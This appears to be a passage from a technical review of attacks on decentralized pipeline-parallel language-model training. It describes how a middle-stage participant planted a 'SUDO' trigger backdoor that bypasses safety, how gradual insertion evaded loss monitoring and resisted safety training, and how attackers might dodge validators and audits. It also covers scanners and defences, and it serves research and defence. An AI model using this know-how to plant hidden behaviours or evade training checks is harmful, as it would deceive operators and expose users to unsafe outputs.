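IOTA launched without the route comparison. In its main check, trusted validators rerun part of a miner's work, including the backward pass, and compare the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A reversed gradient would score −1 and fail. Randomly flipping a share p of the signs gives a similarity of about 1 − 2p, so a gradient with 1 percent of its signs flipped would score about 0.98. Whether it passes depends on how far below 1 the threshold is set to allow for small numerical differences between honest machines.

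## Can a stage plant a hidden behaviour while the loss looks normal?

Every corruption described so far makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, even if the rise in loss is sometimes too small to notice. A backdoor can leave those predictions unaffected because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. Ersoy and colleagues showed that a participant who holds one middle stage can plant a backdoor with hardly any effect on the validation loss.

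### The experiment

The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Instruct was split into four equal stages, and the attacker controlled the second. The run fine-tuned the model on a finance task for 750 steps, with a batch size of 128. The attacker wanted the model to give unsafe answers when the prompt contained the word "SUDO" and behave normally otherwise.

The attacker worked only with the values that passed through its own stage. It never saw the text of the prompts or the model's answers, and it couldn't edit the other stages' weights. But it knew which public model the run had started from and which quarter of the layers it held. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, the researchers' own account, defends both assumptions. It argues that the starting model will usually be public, because owners of proprietary models don't hand them to strangers for training, and that an attacker unsure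 of its position could prepare for every possible stage.

The attacker first used its own copy of the public model to find a change to its stage's weights that would produce the behaviour, then added that change in small portions during the real run. Judging by the published settings, there were ten portions, the last added about a third of the way through. The attacker therefore tampered on little more than 1 percent of the steps, whereas the attacks that Lu and colleagues tested affected at least 30 percent.

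The attacker could compute every message correctly from weights it had altered, so it also did not need to send noise or reversed signs.

### What changed and what didn't

Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled about 80 percent of the finished model's answers safe when the trigger was absent and 6 percent safe when it was present.

The clean run also gave unsafe answers about 20 percent of the time, because the finance training had weakened the model's safety. The backdoor therefore raised the rate from about 20 to 94 percent. An organiser who tested the model without the trigger would have found nothing unusual compared with a clean run.

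Ersoy and colleagues describe the validation loss on the finance task as "negligibly affected". They show only a curve, without final values, so a small rise like that discussed in the previous section remains possible. When they added the whole change at the start of the run, it caused what Gensyn calls a "huge spike" in the validation loss, which an organiser could easily have noticed.

### Why doesn't the average loss register a backdoor?

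Suppose a share q of the validation text contains the trigger. The reported loss is then

L = (1 − q)·L₀ + q·L₁

where L₀ is the loss on ordinary text and L₁ the loss on text with the trigger. If the trigger never occurs, q is zero and L₁ has no effect on the result, however high it is. Even if one example in a thousand contained the trigger and the loss on those examples rose by 5 nats, the average would rise by only 0.005 nats. That is within the variation between random seeds that Dolatabadi and colleagues measured in their own runs.

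The finance validation data also contains few questions that could prompt the unsafe answers the backdoor is meant to produce. Adding "SUDO" to those questions might therefore reveal little, so a test needs harmful requests too.

The obvious way to measure the behaviour is to compare the shares of unsafe answers to the same kind of request with and without the trigger, as Ersoy and colleagues did. An organiser could also detect it by measuring the loss on the right text, such as a safe answer to each harmful request. A rough estimate of the effect treats each answer as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. When the probability of a safe answer falls from 80 to 6 percent, the loss on "safe" rises from 0.22 to 2.81 nats. This increase is as large as some of the collapses in the fine-tuning experiments, but it appears only on text that validation sets don't normally include.

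*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used poisoned training data to plant a trigger that made models produce useless output, and measured success by how much perplexity rose when the trigger was present. An increase of 50 was enough to count as a successful attack, and the measured increase exceeded 200.

Like average loss, accuracy on ordinary inputs can fail to reveal a backdoor. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier with a backdoor, both with and without a defence. The backdoor worked on 99.5 percent of triggered images without the defence and 7.2 percent with it, but both models classified about 80 percent of ordinary images correctly.

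### How much survived safety training?

An organiser may not be able to remove a backdoor by training the finished model to refuse harmful requests. After Ersoy and colleagues did this for 500 steps, the trigger still produced unsafe answers in more than 60 percent of cases, down from 94 percent. The same training erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole change at the start.

However, the safety training was mild. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate in the finance training, so over 500 steps Adam could move a weight by only about 0.00025, or around 1 percent of a weight's typical size. The attacker had prepared its change over the same number of steps at ten times that rate, so the safety training could hardly have reversed it weight by weight. Longer or stronger safety training might have removed more of the behaviour.

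Ersoy and colleagues conclude that inserting a backdoor gradually makes it harder to remove, but their comparison also varies the timing. After the all-at-once insertion, the model went through all 750 steps of finance training, which may have weakened the backdoor before safety training began. Only about 500 steps remained after the last gradual portion. Adding the whole change at step 250 would show whether the backdoor is harder to remove because the attacker inserted it gradually or because the attacker finished later.

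If no training example contains the trigger, no gradient directly penalises what the model does after it, so the backdoor fades only as a side effect of other updates. In the experiment by Seddik and colleagues, half of the 100 trainers were honest. Their updates sometimes weakened the backdoor for a while, but without any checking it kept coming back.

### Can an organiser find a trigger it doesn't know?

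The tests above all require the trigger, which only the attacker knows. Trying every possible trigger is feasible only if the trigger is very short. Testing each of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens on 100 harmful requests would mean generating about 13 million answers. Testing every pair of tokens the same way would mean generating about 1.6 trillion.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search. It relies on three properties that the researchers found in backdoored models:

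- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- It tends to reveal pieces of the data that someone used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- Incomplete or misspelt versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones.

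Those results are for backdoors with a fixed output, such as one particular sentence. Microsoft reports that the scanner works less well when the output varies, as it does in the pipeline attack, where the unsafe answers depend on the request. It is also unclear whether the finished model would reveal the attacker's data, since the attacker used that data to train only one stage, and did so outside the run.

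*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes another method, which needs no memorised data. It trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, because the prompts don't contain the trigger. The method then runs both models on a larger set of prompts to find those where the activations differ most.

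Two of their test cases resemble the pipeline backdoor. Both are Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters that give harmful answers when a prompt ends in a secret suffix. Prompts with the suffix scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An organiser is unlikely to have prompts with the exact suffix, but prompts with a similar one also stood out, at 8 and 6 standard deviations.

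This result is promising for pipeline training because the organiser usually has the clean starting model. However, the test was easier than a real search because Haselhorst and colleagues specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain similar prompts, which is reasonable for a trigger related to a common topic but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

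### Could the organiser catch the attacker during training?

Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work, and nobody seems to have tested a defence against their attack or repeated their experiment. Existing defences check different things, which gives some idea of how they might perform.

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to defend against attacks that disrupt training. The nearly unchanged validation loss suggests that the altered stage still sent fairly normal activations for ordinary text. If those activations shifted slowly, SENTINEL's running average would have shifted with them, so SENTINEL might miss the attack, although the size of the shift at each portion is unknown. Gensyn argues more broadly that checking whether the model is learning may offer no security here.

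Recomputing the stage's work is more promising if the checker starts from an earlier copy of the weights and recomputes the update. The added portion will then show up as a change that the gradients can't explain. A checker that uses the attacker's current weights will find that the outputs are correct and miss the added portion. The defence by Lu and colleagues, in which a neighbour duplicates each stage's calculations, might also work if the duplicate makes its own honest updates and doesn't copy the attacker's weights.

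Seddik and colleagues studied how often such checks are needed. In their setting, one trainer at a time updates the whole model, and the organiser audits a random 10 percent of the steps. They simulated an audit that recognises 90 percent of malicious updates. When the audit catches a trainer, the organiser chooses that trainer less often. This defence cut the backdoor's success to 7.2 percent and added about 3 percent to the computing time.

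A pipeline attacker who tampers with only ten steps would be harder to catch at that audit rate. Each tampered step would have a 9 percent chance of detection, so the chance of catching at least one of the ten would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61 percent. Auditing 30 percent of the steps would raise that chance to 96 percent. The attacker could respond by inserting the behaviour in fewer, larger portions, but at some point these would become visible in the loss, as the all-at-once insertion did.

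Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) instead test behaviour in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*. Every participant has the whole base model and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, which it exchanges with its neighbours. One attacker among 16 participants can make honest participants' models refuse requests that contain a trigger. With no defence, the models of the attacker's neighbours refused 48 to 63 percent of these requests on average.

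In the CHORUS defence, participants prompt each adapter they receive with examples that include a refusal, and measure how readily it copies the refusal. They also look for refusal phrases the adapter may have memorised, and share their findings. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.2 percent without participants needing to know the trigger.

A pipeline participant can't check for a backdoor by prompting its own stage, because a block of middle layers doesn't answer prompts. The organiser would have to assemble all the stages and test the complete model. It would also need a different test, since CHORUS tests for unwanted refusals and the pipeline backdoor removes refusals that the model should make.

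### How far does one experiment go?

Ersoy and colleagues say that their attack works "independent of the learned domain or dataset". The design partly supports this, because the attacker prepares its change without the organiser's data. But the experiment covers only one finance task, and training on another subject could interfere more with the planted behaviour. Training on data that includes many harmful requests with safe answers would be a particularly useful test.

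They also used only one trigger word and one model, and tested an attacker only at the second stage. Size alone may not protect larger models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But that attack works through the training data, so it can change every layer, while an attacker in a larger pipeline may hold much less than a quarter of the model.

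Earlier work found that planting a backdoor from part of a network can be difficult. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) studied small image classifiers in which honest clients held the first layers and a dishonest server held the later ones. The attack succeeded completely in some cases on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, but mostly failed on harder images. Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning was "highly robust" to such attacks.

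The difference probably comes from where each attacker had to make its changes. The server could influence the clients' layers only through the gradients it sent back, and it had no access to their starting weights. The pipeline attacker could put the behaviour directly into its own layers, using a public model that could already recognize both the trigger word and the harmful requests. An attacker in a pipeline that trains from random weights would have no pretrained model to build on, but nobody has tested the attack there.

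## Do the stage's position and the model's depth matter?

The stage's position and the model's depth probably matter, but no study has moved the same corruption from stage to stage while keeping everything else the same. Lu and colleagues let the attacker manipulate a random stage in each iteration and report one perplexity for the whole run. In the main experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues, every stage open to attack has the same share of corrupted replicas, so the experiments don't compare positions. Ersoy and colleagues always attack from the second of four stages, which they chose only to show that an intermediate stage can plant a backdoor.

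The evidence on position is therefore indirect, coming from calculations of how errors spread through a pipeline and from experiments in which whole stages or single layers are missing. The evidence on depth comes from models that also differ in width, training data and many other ways.

### How far do false values reach?

False activations corrupt the updates to all stages, while false activation gradients corrupt only the updates to the stages before the attacker. The table shows the number of affected stages in a 16-stage pipeline.

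| Attacker's stage | Later stages that receive false input | Stages with a wrong update after forward corruption | Stages with a wrong update after backward corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| 13 | 3 | 16 | 12 |

An attacker at a late stage can use false gradients to spoil the updates to much more of the model than an attacker at an early stage can. At stage 2, an attacker can spoil only the update to stage 1, which the organiser usually runs. At stage 13, an attacker can spoil the updates to three quarters of the model.

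In the toy pipeline with four stages, an attacker at a later stage misdirects fewer stages by reversing activations but more by reversing gradients. Reversing activations at stage 2 pushes stages 3 and 4 in the wrong direction, while doing so at stage 3 misdirects only stage 4. With reversed gradients, the attacker at stage 2 misdirects one stage and the attacker at stage 3 misdirects two. These counts don't measure how wrong each update is.

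The immediate rise in loss can be the same whichever stage the attacker controls. In the toy pipeline, reversing the activations at any stage raises the loss on that batch from 0.5 to 4.5. In a Llama 3 model, sending zeros from any stage raises the loss to that of a uniform guess. In these cases, the attacker's position could matter only for the lasting damage to the weights.

False activations may also do more harm late in the pipeline. Sign reversal was mild in pre-training, probably because the later layers learned to undo it. An attacker at stage 2 leaves 14 later stages that can learn to do this, but an attacker at stage 13 leaves three, and nobody has tested whether three are enough.

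### Are early stages more vulnerable?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that they usually are. Their argument rests on the amplification factor G in their bound on the error in a stage's averaged parameter gradient. For stage s, it is

G_s = L_θ⁽ˢ⁾ · L_f⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ · L_f⁽ˢ⁺²⁾ · … · L_f⁽ᵖ⁾

where p is the number of stages. L_θ⁽ˢ⁾ limits how strongly the output of stage s can react to a change in its own weights. Each L_f limits how strongly a later stage's output can react to a change in its input, so it is the most by which that stage can amplify an error. An error from an early stage passes through more stages, which puts more factors in the product. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that organisers should watch the early stages more closely, and they suggest stricter detection thresholds there as future work.

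Adding later stages increases the product of their gains only if those gains exceed 1. The table gives this product for a 16-stage pipeline in which every stage has the same gain.

| Gain per stage | Attacker at stage 2 | Attacker at stage 8 | Attacker at stage 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.80 | 2.14 | 1.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

With a gain of 1.1, an error at stage 2 counts 2.9 times as much as the same error at stage 13. With a gain of 0.95, it counts 0.6 times as much. The factor L_θ could also change which stage is more vulnerable. If stage 13 were 2.9 times as sensitive to its own weights as stage 2 is to its own, the two stages would be equally vulnerable at a gain of 1.1.

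In the worst case, a layer probably has a gain above 1, meaning it amplifies the error. A Llama layer adds its result to its input, so it shrinks every possible error only if the added part counteracts errors in all directions, which is unlikely. But the worst-case gain applies to the direction in which errors grow most, and an ordinary error grows more slowly.

*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports the ratio by which each layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer language model, changes the relative size of an error. The ratio closest to 1 is 1.043, at layer 12, which allows a rough estimate of ordinary growth. If every stage in a 16-stage pipeline had this ratio, an error from stage 2 would grow by a factor of 1.8 and an error from stage 13 by 1.1. The true difference could be larger, smaller or reversed, because every other layer's ratio is further from 1.

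When a corruption scales with the signal, as sign reversal does, the error should be measured relative to the size of the activations. Activations in models of this type tend to grow with depth because each layer adds to them. A late stage that reverses its output therefore creates a larger absolute error than an early one. If errors and activations grew at the same rate, the error would have the same relative size at the output wherever it began.

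The advice to watch early stages also applies only to false activations. A false gradient passes back through the earlier stages, so its growth depends on the product of their gains. With a backward gain of 1.1 per stage, a false gradient from stage 13 is 2.9 times as large when it reaches stage 1, while one from stage 2 arrives at its original size. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that their theory extends easily to gradients, but the extension would make the late stages more vulnerable than the early ones.

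### A missing second derivative

The bound also has a mathematical problem. To calculate its own parameter gradient, stage s needs g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation it sends forward. If that activation shifts by a small δ, g changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation.

The proof instead multiplies δ by the product of the later stages' first derivatives. This gives the change in the pipeline's output, which is a different quantity. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this step a linearisation and list it among the lemma's assumptions, but linearising g would involve H.

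The toy pipeline shows that the difference matters. Suppose stages 3 and 4 have weights of 1.1 and everything else stays the same. The output is then 1.21h₂, and the gradient is

g = 1.21 · (1.21h₂ − 2)

If the activation h₂ shifts by δ, g changes by 1.21² · δ, or about 1.46δ. Stage 2 has an input of 1, so its parameter gradient also changes by about 1.46δ, which exceeds the lemma's bound of 1.21δ.

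The gain enters twice because the error grows on its way to the output and the resulting change in the gradient grows again on its way back. In a 16-stage pipeline of this simple kind, a gain of 1.1 gives a factor of 14.4 at stage 2 and 1.8 at stage 13, compared with 3.8 and 1.3 if the gain entered only once. A gain of 0.95 gives 0.24 and 0.74. Counting the gain twice keeps the stages in the same order but makes the differences between them much larger. Real layers are non-linear, which adds terms for their curvature, and these terms needn't follow the same order.

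Even a corrected G_s would measure only part of the harm, because the lemma covers only the update to the corrupted stage, and forward corruption also changes the updates to the other 15 stages. With AdamW, a stage with three times the gradient error isn't necessarily damaged three times as much. The claim that early stages are more vulnerable is a reasonable hypothesis about false activations, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

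### What happens when a whole stage is lost?

Machines also drop out of decentralized runs without an attack. If every machine holding a stage disappears and nobody has saved a copy, that stage's weights are lost. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tests CheckFree, a method that replaces the lost weights with a weighted average of the two neighbouring stages' weights, counting the neighbour with the larger gradient more heavily. Training then continues from the current batch.

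The method works for middle stages. The table shows how many steps a six-stage, 500-million-parameter model needed to reach a validation loss of 2.85. The step counts are calculated from the training times and times per step that Blagoev and colleagues report.

| Chance of losing a stage in an hour | Steps with exact recovery | Steps with CheckFree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 14,500 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 16,000 |
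| 16% | 10,000 | 22,000 |

At the highest failure rate, the run lasted more than 500 hours, so it would have lost a stage dozens of times. It still reached the same loss, but needed about twice as many steps. After 30,000 steps at this rate, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 17.6 on web text, compared with 16.1 without failures, a difference in loss of 0.09 nats.

The first and last stages are harder to replace. Each has only one neighbour, and according to Blagoev and colleagues, replacing the stage with a copy of that neighbour makes the model much worse. They say this is because the model depends heavily on these two stages and because both, especially the first, do different work from the others. An extended version of the method prepares for losing either stage by swapping the first two stages with each other, and the last two with each other, on half of the training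 batches. The inner stage of each pair then learns to do the outer one's work. The swapping slows training a little even when nothing fails.

These experiments support a distinction between the ends of the pipeline and its middle. They don't show how the middle stages compare with one another, because Blagoev and colleagues don't report the loss separately for each lost stage. A lost stage is also a milder problem than a corrupted one, because its replacement starts with plausible weights and honest training improves them from the next step onward.

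Both studies of disruption keep the stages at the ends of the pipeline honest. If the model depends most on those stages, the experiments leave out the positions where an attacker could do the most damage.

### Which layers can a model do without?

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a more detailed test, which removed one layer at a time from each of two finished 80-layer language models. Removing a layer at the very start raised perplexity above 10,000. Removing a later layer did much less harm, but the harm increased with the layer's depth.

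Most single layers matter little. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, removing a single layer from LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5 for 21 of the 31 layers tested. The smallest increase was 0.22, for layer 12. Removing several deep layers harmed text prediction more than removing several middle ones, but seemed to preserve performance on specific tasks better.

When *No Free Swap* (2026) compared the removal of two different layers from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, position made almost no difference. Removing layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1 percent, and removing layer 15 raised it by 5.4 percent. Removing both raised it by 11.8 percent. *No Free Swap* treats this as evidence that damage grows faster than the number of removed layers, but two independent increases of that size would compound to 10.8 percent, so the interaction between the layers adds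 only about one percentage point.

The order of importance varies between models. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) notes that where redundant layers are found seems to depend on the architecture. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports that a family of vision models can skip many early layers but fewer near the output. It contrasts this with several language model studies that found the most redundancy in the middle and late layers. The 80-layer models don't fit that middle-and-late pattern, since their early layers, apart from the very first, were the easiest to remove.

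The vision study's method would suit pipelines well because a pipeline stage is a run of consecutive layers. The study removes every possible run and records the damage by starting point and length. A 16-layer model has only 136 such runs. Repeating the procedure with false values instead of missing layers would show how a stage's position affects at least the immediate harm.

A missing layer is much less harmful than a corrupted one. If layer 12 is missing, the output of layer 11 goes straight to layer 13. If the participant who holds layer 12 sends noise, the noise also destroys the work of the first 11 layers. An attacker can therefore ruin a model by corrupting a layer that could be removed with little harm.

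The removal results apply more directly to a participant that saves computation by forwarding its input unchanged. Skipping a single layer in the middle of LLaMA-2-7B this way might raise perplexity by only a few tenths, which would be hard to notice on a loss curve. Neither disruption study tested this kind of cheating, even though participants have an obvious incentive to do it.

Removing layers from a finished model may also overstate how much a position matters during training. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) compares models that had feed-forward blocks, one of the two main parts of a layer, in different places from the start of pre-training. Concentrating the blocks in the middle 70 percent of the layers tended to give better results than spreading them evenly. The layers at both ends could therefore do without these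 blocks if the model was trained that way. If a participant sends useless but harmless values throughout a run, other stages may similarly learn to do its work.

### Do deeper models suffer more?

Lu and colleagues split every model over six machines, so their fine-tuning experiments can't show whether the number of machines matters. The models do differ in depth. In their public versions, OPT-350M and Bloom-560M have 24 layers, Bloom-7B has 30 and GPT2-1.5B has 48. When false activations affected half of the steps, GPT2-1.5B had the smallest rise in loss of the four on arXiv abstracts (1.7 nats) but the second largest on web pages (3.8 nats).

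The two Bloom models are the closest to a fair comparison because they belong to the same family. The larger model's loss rose by 2.6 nats on arXiv and 3.4 on web pages, compared with 3.2 and 3.5 for the smaller one. But the larger model is four times as wide and only a quarter deeper, so any real difference is more likely to come from its width. Small differences between models also mean little because the clean runs were poor and some collapsed runs may have reached a ceiling.

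Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models with 8 to 22 stages and one layer per stage. Two are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of several parallel feed-forward blocks. The last column shows how much the final loss of attacked runs with SENTINEL on differed from that of clean runs, in nats.

| Model | Stages | Width | Sequences per step | Text | Corruption | Change in loss |
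|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1.2B | 8 | 2,048 | 80 | C4 | eight kinds, one per run | 0.00 to +0.08 |
| GPT-2 type, 0.25B | 12 | 768 | 64 | three web datasets | mixed, 30,000 steps | +0.02 to +0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 type, 1B (experts) | 15 | 1,024 | 128 | FineWeb-Edu | mixed activations | +0.03 |
| Llama 4 type, 0.4B (experts) | 16 | 512 | 128 | FineWeb-Edu | mixed activations | −0.01 |
| Llama 3, 0.6B | 16 | 1,024 | 96 | three web datasets | mixed, both directions | −0.01 to +0.01 |
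| Llama 3, 4B | 22 | 3,072 | 96 | FineWeb | mixed activations | +0.05 |

Damage shows no trend with the number of stages. Even a clear trend could not be attributed to depth, because width, model size, batch size, text and corruption all change along with it.

The bigger problem is that all these runs used SENTINEL, so they show how well the defence limits the damage in each model but little about how fragile the models are without it. For instance, nobody knows whether mixture-of-experts models are more fragile, although false activations could plausibly send tokens to the wrong experts.

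The 4-billion-parameter run has the most stages, and SENTINEL did worse there than in most of the other runs with mixed corruption. It caught 69 percent of the corrupted workers, compared with 87 to 92 percent in the mixed runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The final loss was 0.046 nats higher than in the clean run, about twice the difference between the smaller model's two clean FineWeb runs. Deeper pipelines may be harder to protect, but the two models were also tested with different mixtures of corruptions, which could explain the results instead.

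The 4-billion-parameter model was also far from fully trained. It saw about 490 million tokens, or one for every eight parameters, and its clean loss was only about 0.16 nats lower than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's on the same text. These results therefore don't show how corruption affects a well-trained model of that size.

When the share of corrupted workers at each stage is fixed, a longer pipeline exposes each batch to more of them simply because it has more stages. The figures below are for the experiments with 37.5 percent corrupted workers, where the first stage and the last two are honest. They assume that all the corrupted workers are active.

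| Stages | Stages open to attack | Average corrupted workers on a route | Chance that a route has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| 16 | 13 | 4.9 | 0.2% |
| 22 | 19 | 7.1 | 0.01% |

Total damage could therefore be greater in a deeper pipeline even if each corruption did the same harm. The amplification bound also grows with depth when the gain exceeds 1. At a gain of 1.1, the product for an attacker at stage 2 is 1.8 with 8 stages, 3.8 with 16 and 6.7 with 22.

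Redundancy could have the opposite effect. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that larger models recover well from lost stages because they have more redundant layers. Their runs don't isolate the effect, because they trained each model size on a different dataset. Redundancy would also help mainly when a stage contributes nothing. It offers little protection when a stage outputs noise, because the noise replaces the whole signal.

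## How far do the results carry over to a real volunteer run?

Most of the measurements come from simulated networks. In the main *SENTINEL* experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues simulated 64 to 256 workers on one to three computers with eight graphics cards each. No worker could drop out, and every batch followed a fixed path. A live run is less orderly, but it probably has far fewer attackers than these experiments, which corrupted a quarter to half of the workers at each open stage.

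### The run on 128 separate machines

The run on 128 rented cloud machines came closer to real conditions. Each worker had its own machine, which the provider could take back at any time. The model had 0.6 billion parameters and 16 stages with eight workers each. Another 32 processes, called trainers, carried batches from stage to stage and chose a worker at each. Three of the eight workers were corrupt at every stage except the first and the last two. Training lasted 2,500 steps of 512 sequences, or about 1.3 billion tokens, more than twice as many as in the main experiments.

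Dolatabadi and colleagues tried two mixtures of corruptions. In the first, workers falsified only gradients and started independently at random times. In the second, they falsified activations or gradients, and 15 percent of them started together. The attacks disrupted training when there was no defence. The researchers plot the loss but give no final values, so the damage is hard to compare with the simulated runs. With SENTINEL on, training continued, although SENTINEL missed a quarter of the corrupted workers in the first mixture and a third in the second.

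The experiment is good evidence that the harm isn't an artefact of fixed routes or of simulating everything on one computer. It doesn't show which corruption did the damage, because many corruptions were active at once. It also gives little information about slow damage. One worker started at about step 2,150, which left only 350 steps for its effects to build up.

### How many batches meet a corrupted worker?

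In this run, a batch could take about 550 billion (8¹³) routes through the 13 open stages, and about 1.2 billion (5¹³) of those avoid every corrupted worker. If all the corrupted workers are active and every worker is equally likely to get a batch, 99.8 percent of batches pass through at least one corrupted worker. Each optimizer step combines 128 small batches, and on about three steps in four, all 128 would pass through at least one corrupted worker.

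The same calculation gives the exposure for smaller numbers of attackers.

| Active corrupted workers | Batches that meet at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in the whole pipeline | 12.5% |
| 6, at different stages | 55% |
| 1 of 8 at each open stage | 82% |
| 2 of 8 at each open stage | 97.6% |
| 3 of 8 at each open stage | 99.8% |

Coordinated timing matters mainly when a defence is running. Without one, corrupted workers stay in the network, so the exposure late in the run is the same whether they started together or one by one. With a defence, an attacker who starts alone may last only five or six steps and affect an eighth of the batches. If 15 percent of the 39 corrupted workers (about six) start together, they could affect 55 percent of batches until SENTINEL bans them. In a separate test on the simulated grid, SENTINEL still worked when up to 60 percent of the attackers acted together, but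 above that it flagged many more honest workers. SENTINEL also discards its flags if they cover more than half of the workers at a stage, on the assumption that the data has changed.

Random routing leaves the average exposure unchanged but spreads it over more workers. All eight workers at the next stage receive a corrupted worker's activations, each for about one batch in eight, whereas in a fixed grid only one worker receives them. This makes little difference if the replicas average their gradients at every step, but in Agora they update separately between averaging rounds. Random routing therefore damages all the replicas directly, while fixed routes would at first confine the damage to one.

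Live networks don't choose workers with equal probability, either. Avraham and colleagues describe a system that sends more batches to workers with higher throughput. A worker that skips its calculation can reply sooner, so it may get more than its share of batches. If three of eight workers were corrupt and twice as fast as the others, they would handle 55 percent of the batches at their stage. Nobody has measured this effect, and slow internet connections would limit it.

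Corrupted volunteers also wouldn't spread evenly over the stages, and SENTINEL needs fewer than half of the workers at each stage to be corrupt. Suppose each of the 13 open stages has eight workers, and each worker has a 25 percent chance of being corrupt. Any one stage then has an 11 percent chance of having four or more corrupt workers, and the chance that this happens in at least one stage is 79 percent. The experiments ruled this out by fixing the number of corrupt workers at each stage.

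Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment keeps an honest majority at every stage, with probability at least 1 − ε, if the number of corrupted workers b satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε))

where d is the number of workers per stage and p the number of stages. For their own grid, with d = 8 and p = 16, the right-hand side is about −13 at 95 percent confidence. The lemma therefore guarantees nothing for a network of that size. It is a cautious bound, since three attackers obviously can't form half of a stage of eight. To cover a 25 percent corrupted share in 16 stages, it would need at least 47 workers per stage.

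### What would a realistic share be?

Avraham and colleagues write that contributors to Pluralis-8B, the 40-day Agora run, worked "alongside a small set of operator nodes". But on 19 May 2026, the run's dashboard showed Pluralis supplying 92 percent of the computing power and outside contributors 8 percent.

The model had seven stages. If Pluralis ran the first and last, and contributors handled 8 percent of the batches at each of the other five, about 34 percent of batches would have passed through at least one contributor's worker. If a tenth of the contributors' capacity had been corrupt, about 4 percent of batches would have passed through a corrupted worker, far below the 99.8 percent in the cloud experiment. A run that depends more on volunteers would be more exposed. The dashboard also shows only one moment of this run.

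A 4 percent exposure could still matter if the false gradients are very large, because a single one could outweigh all the correct gradients a worker accumulates. An Agora step combines 2,048 sequences. With ten workers at a stage, each would accumulate gradients from about 205 sequences, roughly eight of which would have passed through a corrupted worker.

### Would the damage from large gradients be the same?

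Oversized gradients may have done so much damage in the pre-training experiments because the whole model shared one clipping limit, but live networks clip differently. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that each stage of Node-0, an earlier Pluralis run, had its own limit because no worker had access to the whole model's gradient. In Agora, each worker clips its own gradient.

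With separate clipping limits, an oversized gradient shrinks only the updates of the workers it reaches, so the last stages can keep learning. If the shared limit caused the high losses, the loss in a live network might settle near that of a model that uses only token frequencies, instead of rising two or three nats above it. The model would still be useless. Nobody has tested whether the clipping method makes this difference.

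Live networks also have to cope with honest workers whose outputs are slightly wrong. In Node-0, averaging often failed partway, and some workers averaged with only 10 percent of their peers. Their weights then drifted from those of the other replicas, so their activations were a little off. In tests with models of about 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85 percent, and that it recovered fully once the failing workers were gone. This is evidence that training can recover, but the error was much milder than most of the deliberate corruptions.

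### How much compression error can training absorb?

Volunteers' connections are slow, so live networks compress the values that pass between stages. Lossy compression introduces errors into those values, so its effect on training shows how much error a run tolerates when nobody is attacking it.

The newest networks largely avoid the problem. Agora compresses activations about a hundredfold, but it constrains the model's weights so that the part it discards should always be empty, and in principle the compression loses no information.

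Quinque and colleagues instead built narrow passages into some layers of a Llama-type model with 1.5 billion parameters. These layers pass on 32 numbers per token instead of 2,048, at half the precision, for a 128-fold reduction. The model learned almost as well as the original over up to 400 million tokens, and 128-fold compression was only slightly worse than 32-fold. Narrow passages between the layers did much more harm, which Quinque and colleagues attribute to interrupted residual connections, the paths that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. These are early results, from training on about one token for every four parameters.

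*Beyond Top-K* (Ramasinghe, 2025) describes compression that discards values from an otherwise ordinary model. The standard method, top-k, keeps only the largest values. In a pipeline, every stage adds error, the total grows exponentially with depth, and training often fails to converge. Discarding whole columns of the activation matrix allowed stable training even at 90 percent compression, while discarding rows failed completely. The paper gives no final losses, so it isn't clear how much the successful method raises the loss.

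The amount of discarded data is therefore a poor guide to the harm. The harm depends more on whether the remaining values keep a structure that the later layers can use. Wang and colleagues' results with rounded activations also suggest this.

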